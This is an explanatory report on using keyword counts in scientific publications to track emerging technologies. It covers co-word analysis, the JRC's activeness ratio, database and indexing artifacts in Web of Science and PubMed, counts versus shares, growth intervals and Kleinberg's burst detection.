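# Using keyword frequency in publications to track which technologies are gaining or losing importance

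## What a keyword count measures and what "importance" can mean

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including how many appear, who writes them, which earlier works they cite and which words they contain. Analysts can use it to track a technology in the scientific literature. They choose a database of papers and the words that stand for the technology, count the papers containing those words each year, and compare the counts across years or with those for rival technologies. Suppose 50 papers mention a certain type of battery in 2015 and 900 in 2023. Research funders, companies and ministries tend to read a rise like that as a sign that the battery is becoming more important, and a fall as a sign that it is losing importance.

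The analyst knows only that more papers contain the words. Any further conclusion depends on where the words came from and on what "important" means.

### Where the keywords come from

Author keywords are the terms that a paper's authors list to describe its subject. Index terms are subject labels that a database assigns to each paper from a fixed vocabulary, such as the Medical Subject Headings in biomedicine. An analyst can instead use software to extract words and phrases from titles and abstracts.

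Author keywords are current because researchers can use a new term as soon as someone coins it, but their quality depends on the authors' judgement. *Knowledge Discovery Through Co-Word Analysis* (He, 1999) restates three assumptions behind their use: authors choose technical terms carefully, two terms in the same paper reflect a real relation between the things they name, and that relation matters if enough different authors recognise it.

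Index terms remove some of the disorder, since one label can cover several synonyms. But they also introduce what the early literature called the "indexer effect", in which the analyst studies the indexers' picture of a field instead of the researchers'. That picture tends to be out of date because, as He explains, the vocabulary ages, indexers combine terms in ways that fit an older view of the science, and papers take time to enter the database. When experts reviewed the index terms in one French database, most of their comments were favourable, but they complained of labels that were too general, of missing specific terms and of misplaced emphasis. Index terms can also distort trends, because a technology with no label of its own has a count of zero until the database creates one, and then it appears to grow suddenly. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*,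 note that measurements of emergence shift in this way as databases add new terms and classes.

Extracting terms from the text avoids the wait for an indexer. Suominen and Newman (2017), in *Exploring the fundamential conceptual units of technical emergence*, build their measure on noun phrases because these appear in almost every data source, including those without usable citation data. Their software merges variants of the same phrase. It has trouble with old terms that acquire a new meaning and with ordinary phrases that a field uses in a technical sense, such as "center of gravity", and it does not work across languages.

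### From co-word maps to technology watch lists

Keyword analysis of this sort began as sociology in the early 1980s, when a group in Paris wanted to know how scientists win others over to a problem. In *From translations to problematic networks*, Callon, Courtial and colleagues (1983) argued that a scientific article has to both inform readers and convince them that its subject deserves their interest. They also argued that authors define a problem by linking words that stand for existing networks of interest. These links can be found by recording which keywords occur in the same documents. The group called this method co-word analysis and illustrated it on 172 articles, each indexed under one of three keywords.

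Software called LEXIMAPPE followed, and the technique spread to Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. One early study, which He describes, compared keyword maps of aquaculture research for 1979 and 1981. Between those years, "aquaculture development" and "aquaculture techniques" replaced "aquaculture" among the map's central terms. The average number of links per word rose from 2.33 to 2.95, which may mean the field was starting to integrate. Someone tracking only the word "aquaculture" would have missed this and seen a decline.

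Computing power and large databases have since made keyword studies routine, and governments use them. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, runs a detection system that produces lists of early-stage technologies for policymakers. In *Weak signals in Science and Technologies*, Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025) present 221 of these technologies in twelve groups, from battery materials to quantum computing. They hope early detection will help officials support strategic industries, steer research and prepare regulation.

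The system starts with a dictionary. Software extracts words, compound terms and acronyms from the titles, abstracts and keyword fields of about 11 million papers, all published between 2015 and 2021 and listed in the commercial database Scopus. It groups variants of the same concept and turns each concept into a search of the papers from 1996 to 2023. For every concept it then computes a ratio called activeness:

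activeness = papers from 2021–2023 ÷ papers from 1996–2023

If 380 of a concept's 400 papers date from the last three years, its activeness is 95%. A subject whose output grew by a steady 5% a year over the whole period would score about 18%. Concepts with high scores become candidates. Filters and human reviewers then remove misspellings, conference names and sets of papers that have little in common. Analysts rewrite the search for each remaining concept and add patents and EU-funded projects.

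Eulaerts and colleagues say they treat a surge in papers as a proxy for a new technological development. They also warn that the system can pick up an old technology that has acquired a new name. Even after manual checks, the final list contains "industry 5.0", which they describe as "not a technology as such" but a way of thinking about manufacturing. It scores well because people have started writing about it, which is all the ratio measures.

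### Five meanings of importance

A ministry that asks which technologies matter may have any of five things in mind. *Research attention* is how much work researchers devote to a technology. *Influence on other research* is how much other work builds on it. *Technical performance* is how well it does its job, such as how much energy a battery stores per kilogram. *Adoption* is its actual use by firms, people or institutions, and *economic effect* is the change it causes in output, costs and incomes. Any of these can change without the others, and a paper count directly measures only research attention. It does so imperfectly, because a paper may mention a technology only in passing, or be about it but use another name.

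Treating attention as a sign of influence assumes that researchers who name a technology also build on it. Citations test this assumption better than keyword counts do, and so, in part, do the network measures later in this report. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) combines counts with citations in its *Critical Technology Tracker*, which covers 74 technologies. According to the tracker's home page, ASPI writes a separate database search for each technology and then counts only the 10% of papers that other researchers cite most.

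Keyword counts are less directly related to technical performance. Using them to infer it assumes that effort brings improvement, or that researchers take up a technology because it has begun to work. Either may be true, but a hard problem also attracts papers because nobody has solved it. Eulaerts and colleagues make this inference about reconfigurable intelligent surfaces, panels that redirect radio waves under electronic control. Papers on the subject go back more than two decades, and its activeness is 95%. They take this as a sign that the technology has recently begun to approach maturity. They may be right, but activeness would also be 95% if many researchers had taken up the subject in 2021 and no panel had improved since.

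ASPI draws a similar inference on a larger scale. Its 2026 update puts China first in 69 of the 74 technologies for the years 2021 to 2025. The institute says the tracker measures the intensity of a country's research, not its current technological level, but adds that the data indicate its future level. It also assigns 41 technologies a high "monopoly risk" because one country publishes more than three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest competitor and hosts at least eight of the ten leading institutions. Both criteria describe who does the research. Showing that a country could monopolise the supply of a product would also require evidence about factories, know-how and markets, which a search of papers does not provide.

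Publication counts can be a poor guide to adoption. Some technologies spread with hardly any new science behind them. Rotolo and colleagues give the example of aircraft builders in the 1930s, who replaced dome-shaped rivet heads with flush ones. This greatly improved aerodynamics but required no scientific breakthrough. They also point out that smartphones mostly combined existing technologies. An analyst who waited for a rise in publications could have missed both. Research can also fail to move towards the market. Eulaerts and colleagues find that European organisations file fewer patents than Chinese and American ones even in areas where Europe leads the research, and a patent is only a step towards use. Direct evidence of adoption has to come from other sources, such as surveys of firms.

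Estimating a technology's economic effect from keyword counts requires every assumption needed to estimate its adoption, plus one about how much each use is worth. A widely used technology may save its users very little compared with what they had before, while another used in a few hundred plants may reshape an industry.

The Dutch government considered more than publications when it chose its priority technologies. While preparing its National Technology Strategy, the economics ministry commissioned *Quantitative Analysis of Dutch Research* (Hellwig and Rucco, 2023), which covers 44 key technologies. The strategy names ten priorities. According to Netherlands Innovation Network's *The National Technology Strategy in the Netherlands Defines 10 priorities*, the criteria are a technology's contribution to national earnings, its role in societal challenges, its importance for national security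 and the prospect of Dutch leadership. A publication search can help assess leadership in research, but is of little use for assessing earnings or security. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2026) likewise uses different evidence for each stage when it assesses the country's position: publications for knowledge, patents for technology, and startups and investment for entrepreneurship.

### What makes a technology "emerging"

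Most keyword studies aim to find rising technologies, which are usually called "emerging". Rotolo and colleagues found that the word was widely used but had no agreed meaning, so they built a definition from the common elements of twelve studies that define it. They define an emerging technology as one that is radically novel, grows relatively fast, stays coherent over time, and could have a considerable impact on the economy and society. They also describe it as uncertain and ambiguous, because its most prominent impact is still to come.

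| Attribute | Meaning | Definitions that include it (of 12) | What keyword data can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical novelty | A different basic principle, or a known one in a new domain | 2 | In retrospect, the first use of a term or a new cluster of terms |
| Relatively fast growth | Faster growth than other technologies in the same domain | 3 | Growth in research output, once the papers exist |
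| Coherence | A separate identity that lasts | 4 | Some signs: fewer rival names, a common abbreviation |
| Prominent impact | Change in one domain or across society | 9 | In retrospect, effects on research only |
| Uncertainty and ambiguity | Open outcomes and conflicting ideas of what the technology is for | 7 | Very little |

Only three of the twelve definitions include growth, yet Rotolo and colleagues judge it to be perhaps the attribute that researchers measure most often. Nine definitions include impact, which researchers mostly take for granted. Researchers have measured what their data make easy to measure. This need not be a mistake, as long as nobody reports fast growth in papers as though it were the whole of emergence.

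A new word is also weak evidence of novelty. Wireless communication began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It then carried telegraph messages to places that wires could not reach, such as lighthouses, and later voice and data. It was radically new in each domain, although the underlying technology was old. A search for the first appearance of "wireless" would find only one of these beginnings.

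Timing is the harder problem, because keyword counts describe past emergence much better than they detect emergence under way. In the sequence that Rotolo and colleagues sketch, a technology is most novel before its growth begins, while several communities still disagree about what it is and what to call it. Publications take off later, when the technology is already less novel. To detect emergence as it happens, Rotolo and colleagues recommend reading news articles, editorials and reviews, and they suggest that funding data may reveal growth earlier than papers do.

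### Base rate, precision and recall

An invented example shows which numbers are needed to judge whether a keyword method can pick out technologies that will succeed. A ministry watches 200 candidate technologies, and ten years later 20 of them are in wide use. The base rate, the proportion of all candidates that succeeded, is 20 out of 200, or 10%. At the start, a keyword method had flagged 30 candidates as promising, and 12 of those were among the 20 successes.

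Precision is the proportion of flagged candidates that succeeded, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. Recall is the proportion of successful candidates that the method flagged, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the ministry had picked 30 candidates at random, it could have expected about three successes, so the method did four times as well as chance. But if 80 of the 200 candidates had succeeded, the base rate would also have been 40%, and the same precision would have been no better than chance. High recall doesn't prove much by itself either, since a method that flags all 200 candidates has a recall of 100%.

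Suppose a researcher starts from the 20 successes, looks back, and finds that keyword counts rose early for 12 of them, a recall of 60%. The study leaves out the 18 technologies whose counts rose just as early but which did not succeed, so the researcher cannot calculate precision. Rotolo and colleagues observe that studies of emergence often lack a comparison group of technologies that might have emerged but did not. Suominen and Newman acknowledge that their own method lacks a counterfactual and cannot separate good ideas from bad ones.

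The ministry also has to decide what counts as success before it scores anything. With the same list of 30 flagged technologies, perhaps 25 pass if success means still more papers, for a precision of 83%, but only 12 pass if it means wide use, for a precision of 40%.

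## Choosing the documents and defining the terms

The choice of documents can itself create a trend. Fosso Wamba and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a commercial database of research papers, for "artificial intelligence", and their count of AI papers at least doubled in 1991. Liu (2021), in *Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection*, traced this jump largely to the database. The search covered titles, abstracts and keywords, but the Web of Science holds almost no abstracts or keywords for papers from before 1990, so most of those papers could match only through their titles. In its main science index, 0.5% of the records for 1989 have an abstract, compared with 7.7% for 1990 and 66% for 1991.

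### A database or a few venues

A general database suits a technology such as the battery, on which chemists, physicists and engineers publish in hundreds of journals. It lets an analyst track the technology's spread from one field to another. But Liu points out that the Web of Science has changed its coverage of regional and non-English journals, and that universities subscribe to different versions of it, so two analysts who run the same search can get different counts.

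Free catalogues have gaps too. Tavazzi, Percia David and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Technological Convergence in Encryption Technologies with Proximity Indices*, used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They discarded half their dataset because the records had no reference lists. They also found too many papers dated January and spread them over the year. The excess would badly distort monthly counts, though it has little effect on annual ones.

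Searching a database for a popular term also brings in papers that have little to do with the technology. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) avoided database searches in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* because, they say, AI terms now appear in so many disciplines that a search would collect a lot of peripheral work. They chose five leading conferences instead, since AI researchers publish much of their newest work at conferences. ACL covers language processing, CVPR covers computer vision, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general. Their corpus, the set of documents in which they count terms, contains 80,814 papers that these conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. The annual total grew from 2,445 to 19,800.

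With a corpus like this, the analyst knows how many papers there are each year and that all of them passed review at a selective venue. However, Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they may undercount very new topics, which often appear first at the workshops they left out. The corpus also gives little information about AI in hospitals or factories, because people who apply AI there mostly publish elsewhere.

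The mix of subjects can change even when the list of venues is fixed. CVPR supplied 32% of the corpus in 2017 but only 14% in 2025, because the other conferences grew faster. If a computer vision technique appeared in 10% of CVPR papers every year and nowhere else, its share of the whole corpus would fall from 3.2% to 1.4%, even though vision researchers were still just as interested in it. Plotting each conference separately, as Khanbayov and Kurban do for the leading topics, reveals such false declines.

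### Which part of the paper to search

A technology named in a paper's title is usually what the paper is about, but titles are short, so a search limited to them misses papers in which the technology is one of several methods. Searching abstracts finds more of these papers, but also more passing mentions. Author keywords come from the people who know the paper best, but many papers have none. *Bibliometric analysis of the world scientific production in Chemical Engineering during 2000-2011* (2020) describes a corpus of chemical engineering papers in which all records had a title but only 66.9% had author keywords.

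Missing author keywords distort a trend when the share of records without them changes over time. According to Liu, 24.8% of the 1991 records in the Web of Science's main science index have author keywords, compared with 63.2% of the 2019 records. If 1% of keyword lists named a technology in both years, an analyst who divided by all records would see its share rise from 0.25% to 0.63%. Dividing by the number of records that have author keywords avoids this distortion.

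Sometimes too many records lack author keywords for the gap to be corrected. *Increasing health policy and systems research capacity in low- and middle-income countries* found no author keywords for about six in seven of the papers it examined from 2001 to 2011 in PubMed, the free database of biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine, and used index terms instead.

The Web of Science also automatically generates its own keywords, called Keywords Plus, from terms that occur more than once in the titles of the works a paper cites. In *Comparing keywords plus of WOS and author keywords*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2016) compared these terms with author keywords in papers about patient adherence, which is how closely patients follow their treatment. Keywords Plus terms were more numerous and broader. They worked as well as author keywords for mapping the structure of the field,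 but they covered the content of individual papers less fully.

The weakness in individual papers matters more for a trend than for a map of a field. A map can tolerate many small errors because it depends on patterns across thousands of papers, but a count misses every paper that lacks the right term. Keywords Plus terms also lag behind the field, because a paper can only cite work that already exists. A new technology will appear in them late, and an old one may remain after authors have stopped naming it. The choice between author keywords and Keywords Plus also changes the ranking of topics. In *Publication Trends in Physics Education* (2017), only half of the ten most common author keywords were also among the ten most common Keywords Plus terms.

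Index terms leave out passing mentions because, as *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* explains, an indexer labels only the main topics of a paper. The indexer can also separate meanings that a text search would mix, such as "neural" in neural pathways and in neural networks. But index terms can only track technologies that are in the indexing vocabulary. Tavazzi and colleagues started with 36 encryption technologies that experts had named, and found only 25 of them among the roughly 65,000 concepts that OpenAlex used as labels.

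For a new technology, author keywords or words from titles and abstracts are usually a better source than index terms. Index terms are more useful for an established technology with a stable label, especially if its name has other meanings.

### One phrase or a family of terms

A count of a single phrase is easy to report, and other people can repeat it, but it misses papers where the technology goes by another name. Counting a term family, which is all the spellings, abbreviations and synonyms that the analyst treats as one technology, catches more of those papers, but the analyst has to decide which terms to include.

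Even trivial variants of a term can appear alongside different words. *An emerging field*, a study of research on the training of biomedical scientists, found that "professional development" often appeared alongside "postdoctoral" and "postdoc" but not alongside "postdoctoral researchers", although all three refer to the same people.

Khanbayov and Kurban's corpus shows how much the counting rule matters. They used KeyBERT, a program that represents a paper's text and each candidate phrase as lists of numbers and ranks the phrases by how closely their numbers match the text's. They then matched the top-ranked phrases to a standard vocabulary for each conference. For some topics, they report both a narrow count based on one label and a broader count.

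| Topic | Papers in 2025, single label | Papers in 2025, broader rule | What the broader rule includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | about 1,296 | 3,720 | Any keyword containing "language model" |
| Reinforcement learning | about 595 | about 1,202 | The label plus subtopics such as deep, offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning |

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lead reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, by about 2.2 to 1 with single labels and about 3.1 to 1 with the broader rules. But comparing the single label "large language models" with the whole reinforcement learning family would give 1,296 against 1,202, nearly a tie. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, would appear to lead both, because Khanbayov and Kurban's count of all diffusion-related labels for 2025 is about 2,101.

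The two broader rules also differ in how they group keywords: the reinforcement learning rule covers recognised branches of one subject, while the language model rule matches a string of characters. The language model count therefore includes vision-language models, which combine images and text, and small language models. It would miss a paper whose only relevant keyword was "LLM", unless the software had already expanded the abbreviation.

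This affects how sudden the change looks. The string "language model" matched fewer than 340 papers a year through 2022, before the chatbot boom, and the count then grew more than tenfold by 2025. At ACL, the count for the label "large language models" grew almost ninetyfold over the same three years, from 5 papers to 447. The first figure is the better measure of research on language models in general, because the second shows how quickly one name for them caught on at one conference.

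Khanbayov and Kurban treat "LLM", "large language model" and "large language models" as one family when they combine conferences, but their overall ranking of topics lists the singular and the plural separately. The ranking includes a volume score, based on average papers per year, on which the largest topic gets 1.00. Reinforcement learning scores 1.00, "large language model" 0.69 and "large language models" 0.50. Unless many papers include both forms, the merged topic would have the highest volume, so reinforcement learning probably ranks first on volume only because the two forms are counted separately.

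Growth rates can be even more sensitive to the choice of keyword. Between 2024 and 2025, papers with the keyword "agent" increased 4.3-fold, "multi-agent system" 4.7-fold, "agents" 8.3-fold and "LLM agents" 11-fold. All four terms describe overlapping work on AI systems that carry out tasks, and together they account for only a little over 150 papers in 2025. Analysts can avoid picking whichever term shows the most striking growth by writing down the family of terms before looking at the counts. They should also count each paper once, even if it contains several of the terms.

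A good family of terms also has to suit every community in the corpus. Khanbayov and Kurban note that ACL authors tend to choose keywords that name the task, such as "named entity recognition" (finding the names of people and places in a text), while ICML authors tend to name the method. A family of only method names would therefore undercount a technique's use at ACL.

### Abbreviations and words with several meanings

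Abbreviations cause problems whether the analyst includes them or not. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, found a clear case while tracing the history of sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug that US regulators approved in 2013. Gracia works for Loxyn, a French company with a commercial interest in a detector of emerging topics, whose design it keeps secret. The paper also lists defects in PubMed data that affect anyone who counts terms there.

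An annotation service that links words in PubMed records to concepts treated "SOF" as the drug sofosbuvir, but reproductive biologists have used the abbreviation since the 1970s for synthetic oviductal fluid, in which they grow embryos. By July 2011, the service had linked 34 records to the drug, 26 of them wrongly. The other eight all used the drug's code name, PSI-7977, so a search for "sofosbuvir" would have missed them. A search for "SOF" would have returned embryo research.

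Homonyms like this make a technology seem to have existed, and perhaps to have grown slowly, decades before anyone invented it. Gracia looked for other cases by comparing how often each spelling occurred in old and recent records. This search led to 52 confirmed homonyms, which affected about 2.4 million links between records and concepts, and Gracia estimates that some 800 more have yet to be confirmed. The annotation service had also tagged papers from before 2020 with COVID-19, because they mentioned the SARS epidemic of 2003 or contained the word "pandemic". These totals come from an internal catalogue, so outsiders can't easily check them, but anyone can look up an individual case such as SOF.

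Full words can be ambiguous too. Araújo, Abreu and Louçã (2023), in *The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords*, studied papers with the author keyword "complexity" in seven fields. Computer scientists often use the word for the computing resources a problem requires, and biologists may use it for the variety of a habitat. In economics, a rapidly growing literature uses "economic complexity" for the diversity and sophistication of what a country produces. Araújo and colleagues think this literature has little in common with the older study of complex systems, yet its papers add to the same keyword count. Papers with the keyword increased about sixfold in economics between 2000–2004 and 2019–2023, but the count alone doesn't show how much of that growth comes from each meaning.

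One solution is to count an ambiguous term only when the same record contains the full name or a word from the right field. For example, "SOF" might count only when "hepatitis" also appears. This removes most false matches, but it also excludes papers whose authors consider the abbreviation too familiar to explain. As more authors drop the full name, this rule will produce a false decline. A later section covers this and other effects of changing vocabulary. Gracia adds that an abbreviation may be ambiguous in one period and safe in another, so the analyst has to test it in each.

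### False rises and declines in PubMed's index terms

PubMed's index terms avoid some of these problems but bring others. They come from the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), which the National Library of Medicine revises every year.

New subject headings can create false rises, because the National Library of Medicine doesn't usually add them to older papers. Gracia found one heading that already had 1,411 records on the day it was created, which would look like a sudden surge on a chart.

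The library makes exceptions to its rule. According to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), the library added the label "Systematic Review" to older records when it introduced the label for 2019. Gracia also found a heading from 2019 on articles from 2006, and 931 records that the library had completed before 2018 now have that heading. An analyst who dates a technology from the first paper with its heading can therefore be years too early or too late.

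A heading may also be added long after research on a topic begins. MeSH had no heading for federated learning, a way to train a model on data that stay with their separate owners, until January 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban list it among the topics that were growing fast at AI conferences in 2022 and then levelled off. A count based on the MeSH heading would make federated learning look new in 2025, when its fastest growth among AI researchers was already over.

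False declines tend to appear at the end of a series, where readers look for recent changes. Before the National Library of Medicine automated its indexing, a paper could wait many months for its index terms. Counts for the latest year were therefore too low, and a technology could seem to be fading because its newest papers had not yet been indexed. Automation has largely removed the backlog, but smaller delays remain. Gracia found that three months after the end of June 2025, PubMed held 97.9% of that month's records. According to the library's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026), the indexing software also keeps assigning some of the previous year's terms for two to three months each January while the library retrains it. The library corrects those records later, so a count made in February will differ from one made in June.

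The switch to automated indexing can make a technology appear to gain or lose importance. The National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) announced that by mid-2022 software would index all new papers in MEDLINE, the part of PubMed that carries MeSH terms, with people checking some of the results. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) reports deficiencies in 47% of 711 automatically indexed records from early 2023. The index terms left out an important concept in 43% of the records, and in about 10% the software used a general term although a more precise one existed. An omission lowers the count for a technology, while an overly general term moves a paper from the count for a specific technology to the count for a broader field.

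In April 2024 the library changed the software again. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024), the new system correctly applies 50% more terms than the old one. Suppose 100 papers a year deal with a certain technology, and the old software labelled 50 of them correctly. If the average improvement held for this label, the new software would label 75 correctly. The technology would appear to grow by half, even though the number of papers about it hadn't changed.

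Automated indexing also confuses homonyms that human indexers used to tell apart. The older software labelled an article on chronic urticaria, a skin condition, with the heading for copper, probably because the authors abbreviated the condition to "CU". The newer system still makes such mistakes. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 1,705 records in which the system had wrongly assigned the heading for the apple tree to 135, where "apple" was a figure of speech or part of a name.

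None of these studies measured how much the 2022 switch changed the trend for a typical technology. Gracia observed an effect but did not estimate its size, and Amar-Zifkin and colleagues did not compare the software with human indexers. Since 2018, however, each completed record has included the method used to assign its index terms, so an analyst can plot the human and automated periods separately and distrust any jump at the boundary.

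### Checks to run before trusting a count

The easiest check is to read the oldest matching papers. If a search for a drug first described in 2010 returns papers from 1985, the term has another meaning or someone has attached the label to the wrong records. Reading twenty titles is often enough to reveal a problem like SOF, which a chart of annual totals doesn't show.

The analyst can estimate the remaining error by labelling a random sample by hand. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues offer a good model. Two librarians independently wrote down the main concepts of each record before seeing the software's terms, and other team members settled disagreements. For a trend, the analyst should draw separate samples from early and late years, because the error rate may change. Suppose matches rise from 100 to 200, but 95% are genuine in the first year and only 70% in the last. Genuine papers then rise from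 95 to 140, an increase of 47% instead of 100%. A sample of 100 papers per period is enough to detect a drop from 95% to 70%. To estimate what the search misses, the analyst can run a much looser search and read a sample of the papers that only the looser search finds.

The analyst should also keep a dated copy of the data. *Characterizing curation* (2026), a conference talk on MEDLINE, warns that a record's index terms can change from one day to the next. When Gracia added about nine months of updates to a frozen copy of PubMed and ran the same detector again, it selected the same twenty topics, but eight of them changed rank. The National Library of Medicine publishes a complete set of files each year, with checksums that let users confirm they have identical copies. Where a licence forbids sharing the original text, an analyst can still publish the labels, the counts and the exact search,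 as Khanbayov and Kurban do.

Finally, the analyst should repeat the count with a narrow, a medium and a broad list of terms, and with each abbreviation left out in turn. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers on large language models rises under both the single label and the broader rule, and it exceeds the number on reinforcement learning when both topics are counted the same way. The size of that lead depends on the counting rule, so a careful analyst would report it as a range, from about two to three times as many papers.

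## Measuring a rise: counts, shares, bursts and emergence scores

The number of papers about a technology can grow simply because researchers are publishing more papers about everything. In the five AI conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, papers on reinforcement learning rose from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold increase. Over the same years the whole corpus grew 8.1-fold. Analysts correct for this by tracking the technology's share:

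share = papers naming the technology in a year ÷ all papers in the corpus that year

By this measure reinforcement learning hardly moved, while diffusion models gained a lot of ground.

| Topic and period | Papers | Whole corpus | Share | Rise in count | Rise in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, 2017 to 2025 | 138 → 1,202 | 2,445 → 19,800 | 5.6% → 6.1% | 8.7-fold | 1.08-fold |
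| Diffusion models, 2022 to 2025 | 128 → 2,101 | 8,733 → 19,800 | 1.5% → 10.6% | 16-fold | 7-fold |

The rise in a count equals the rise in share multiplied by the growth of the corpus. Papers on diffusion models rose 16-fold because their share rose 7.2-fold and the corpus grew 2.3-fold. Khanbayov and Kurban describe the growth of reinforcement learning as steady compounding, which is true of the count, but nearly all of that increase came from the conferences getting larger.

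Using shares also avoids false declines. ACL, the language-processing conference, accepted 3,113 papers in 2023 and 2,755 in 2024. A topic that made up 4% of accepted papers in both years would have gone from about 125 papers to 110, so a chart of counts would show a 12% decline.

### When a share falls but the work grows

Suppose papers on a technique go from 100 out of 2,000 to 200 out of 8,000. The technique's share has halved, from 5% to 2.5%, although researchers now write twice as many papers about it. Khanbayov and Kurban see a similar pattern at NeurIPS, where established subjects kept a high volume of papers but lost share to large language models and other newer subjects.

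Terms often appear in more papers without appearing in a larger share of them, even when analysts have picked them out as promising. Liu and Porter flagged 605 terms as emerging in research on nano-enabled drug delivery, which uses tiny particles to carry medicines through the body (*A 3-dimensional Analysis for Evaluating Technology Emergence Indicators*, 2020). In the next three years, 560 of the terms appeared in more papers than in the three years before, but only 346 appeared in a larger share of papers. So at least 214 terms, more than a third of the list, gained papers without gaining share.

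The count and the share are both correct, but they suit different decisions. A university deciding how many specialists to hire needs the count, because 200 papers a year involve more people than 100 papers do. A funder dividing a fixed budget among rival approaches will learn more from the share.

The choice of denominator also matters, because a technology can lose share within its field while gaining share of all science. If battery research grows from 1% to 3% of all science while one type of battery falls from 20% to 10% of battery research, that type's share of all science rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. A report that gives only one of these shares should state the denominator.

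### Growth rates and small numbers

The growth rate for a single year is:

annual growth = (this year's papers − last year's papers) ÷ last year's papers

Over a longer period, analysts usually report the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would lead from the first count to the last:

compound growth = (last count ÷ first count)^(1 ÷ number of years) − 1

For reinforcement learning this comes to 31.1% a year from 2017 to 2025, only slightly more than the 29.9% a year for the whole corpus. The formula also uses only the first and last years, so an unusual value in either can distort the result.

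Growth rates are least reliable when counts are small. A topic that goes from one paper to four has quadrupled, but three extra papers may come from one research group. A rough interval shows how much chance could matter. It treats each count as a random draw around an underlying rate:

ratio = later count ÷ earlier count

margin = e^(1.96 × √(1 ÷ earlier count + 1 ÷ later count))

The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by the margin to the ratio multiplied by the margin. The last two rows below use Khanbayov and Kurban's counts for 2024 and 2025.

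| Topic | Papers | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 → 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 to 36 |
| World models (systems that predict how an environment will change) | 10 → 40 | 4.0 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Reasoning | 47 → 216 | 4.6 | 3.4 to 6.3 |

The invented topic may have grown enormously or shrunk. World models almost certainly grew, though perhaps only twofold. To convert growth in the paper count to growth in share, the analyst divides the estimate and both ends of its interval by the growth of the corpus. The corpus grew 1.38-fold that year, so the share of papers on world models rose about 2.9-fold, with an interval from 1.5 to 5.8.

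The same calculation for reinforcement learning shows that its share changed by a factor of 1.08 from 2017 to 2025, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.28. Because the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no gain in share.

The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals because papers don't appear independently. A special issue or a new workshop can produce twenty at once. The formula also leaves out search errors. If the interval is too wide to be useful, the analyst can pool two or three years at each end, or require a minimum count before calculating any growth rate.

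Averaging yearly growth rates makes small numbers even more misleading. A term that goes from 10 papers to 30 and back to 10 grows by 200% and then shrinks by 67%. Its average growth is 67%, although it ends at the same count. *Detecting Emerging Topics*, a chapter of an online textbook, ranks terms by their average yearly growth in a sample of 120 papers from one journal. "Covid-19" comes first with 556%, which makes sense, but "number", "top" and the equals sign come third, fourth and fifth. The chapter warns about growth from a low base and advises setting a minimum frequency.

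Combining growth and volume in one score can hide growth. Khanbayov and Kurban's popularity score includes a trend component based on the ratio of a topic's recent papers to its papers from 2017 to 2021, rescaled so that the lowest ratio becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Large language models had so few early papers that their ratio is about 300, so a topic with twice as many recent papers as early ones scores less than 0.01. Reinforcement learning scores 0.00, and the paper gives it as an example of a topic that is "no longer growing", although its count rose every year. Taking logarithms of the ratios before rescaling would have kept such differences visible.

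### Finding when a rise began: burst detection

A growth rate compares two dates, but doesn't show when a rise started or how long it lasted. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, developed a method for finding bursts, periods when a term appears much more often than usual. The method was meant for organising a large personal archive of e-mail, where messages arrive one at a time. Papers arrive in batches, so the article includes a second version for batches, which also suits yearly counts.

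The simplest version assumes that a term is always in one of two states. In the ordinary state, its expected share of papers is p₀, its average over the whole period. In the burst state, its expected share is p₁ = s × p₀, where the analyst chooses s. The method then looks for the sequence of states that fits the yearly counts well without switching too often. To do this, it gives each year a cost that is low when the observed count is likely in that state and high when it is unlikely:

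cost of a year in state i = −ln[C(d, r) × pᵢ^r × (1 − pᵢ)^(d − r)]

Here d is the number of papers that year, r is the number containing the term, and C(d, r) is the number of ways to choose r papers from d. The expression inside the brackets is the probability that exactly r papers contain the term.

Each switch from the ordinary state to the burst state adds a penalty of γ × ln(n), where n is the number of years and γ is a second setting, usually 1. Switching back adds no penalty. The best sequence has the lowest total penalty.

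An invented corpus has 10,000 papers a year for five years, and a term appears in 50, 50, 60, 150 and 140 of them. The total is 450 papers out of 50,000, so p₀ is 0.9%, or 90 papers a year. With s = 2, p₁ is 1.8%, or 180 papers a year. The table shows how much lower each year's cost is in the burst state than in the ordinary state.

| Year | Papers with the term | Saving from the burst state |
|---|---|---|
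| 1 | 50 | −56.1 |
| 2 | 50 | −56.1 |
| 3 | 60 | −49.1 |
| 4 | 150 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 140 | 7.1 |

The burst state fits the first three years badly. In years four and five it reduces the penalty for poor fit by 21.2 in total, which exceeds the penalty of ln(5), or 1.6, for entering it. The sequence with the lowest total penalty is therefore three ordinary years followed by a two-year burst. Kleinberg calls the 21.2 reduction the weight of the burst, and uses weights to rank the bursts of different terms.

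The switching penalty keeps a long burst in one piece. Leaving the burst state for a weak year would add the penalty of 1.6 again on re-entry, so the method stays in the burst state unless the ordinary state fits that year better by more than 1.6.

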